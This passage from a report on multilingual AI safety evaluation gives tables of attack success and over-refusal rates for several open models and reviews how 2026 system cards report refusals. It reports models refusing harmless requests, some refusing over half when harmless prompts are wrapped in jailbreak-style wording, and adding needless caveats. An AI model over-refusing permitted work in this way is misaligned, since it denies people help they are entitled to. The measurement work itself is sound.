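|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 0.5 | 45.1 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 | 2.8 | 29.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
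| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

English results were a poor guide to the other languages. Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the English HarmBench prompts but answered 13.7% of the translated ones unsafely. Llama was less safe on the English prompts than on the translated ones.

On the WildGuardMix prompts, the three models with an attack success rate (ASR) below 3% also have the most over-refusal. On HarmBench, however, Qwen3.5-27B combines a low ASR with low over-refusal, so a model can resist attacks without refusing a third of harmless requests, at least when the questions are direct. When the researchers placed the harmless HarmBench prompts inside wording typical of jailbreaks, over-refusal rose to 31.1% for Qwen3.5 and 56.0% for GPT-OSS.

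The disputed harmless labels inflate these rates but can't account for all of GPT-OSS's refusals. Human raters rejected 35% of WildGuardMix's harmless labels. Even if that share of the prompts labeled harmless deserved a refusal and the model refused every one of them, it would still have wrongly refused at least another 10% of the prompts.

Like any count of refusals, the survey misses what safety training took away from the answers that the models did give.

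### What developers publish

The developers of the leading commercial models could directly measure how much safety training reduces general ability, since they have versions without it. Their 2026 system cards contain some figures on over-refusal, but hardly any are broken down by language.

Anthropic pools its results for Claude Fable 5.1 across the seven languages it tested. Without a system prompt, the model refused none of the harmless requests. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer website, it refused 0.34% of them, while the share of harmful requests handled safely rose from 94.67% to 99.53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 similarly shows that refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49% with the system prompt, and safe handling of harmful requests rose from 96.94% to 98.51%.

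The pooled rate of outright refusals is zero, so the rate is zero in each of the seven languages. The pooled safety rate of 94.67% is much less informative about individual languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, the model could have failed equally often in all seven, or on 37% of the prompts in one language and none in the others. The second case is improbable, but the published figure doesn't exclude it. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports only minimal differences in safety among the same seven languages.

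OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors, refuses fewer harmless ones, and adds fewer needless caveats, which can make an answer less useful even when the model doesn't refuse. The card doesn't break these results down by language, so they could not reveal a gap between English and Vietnamese like the one in Gemma.
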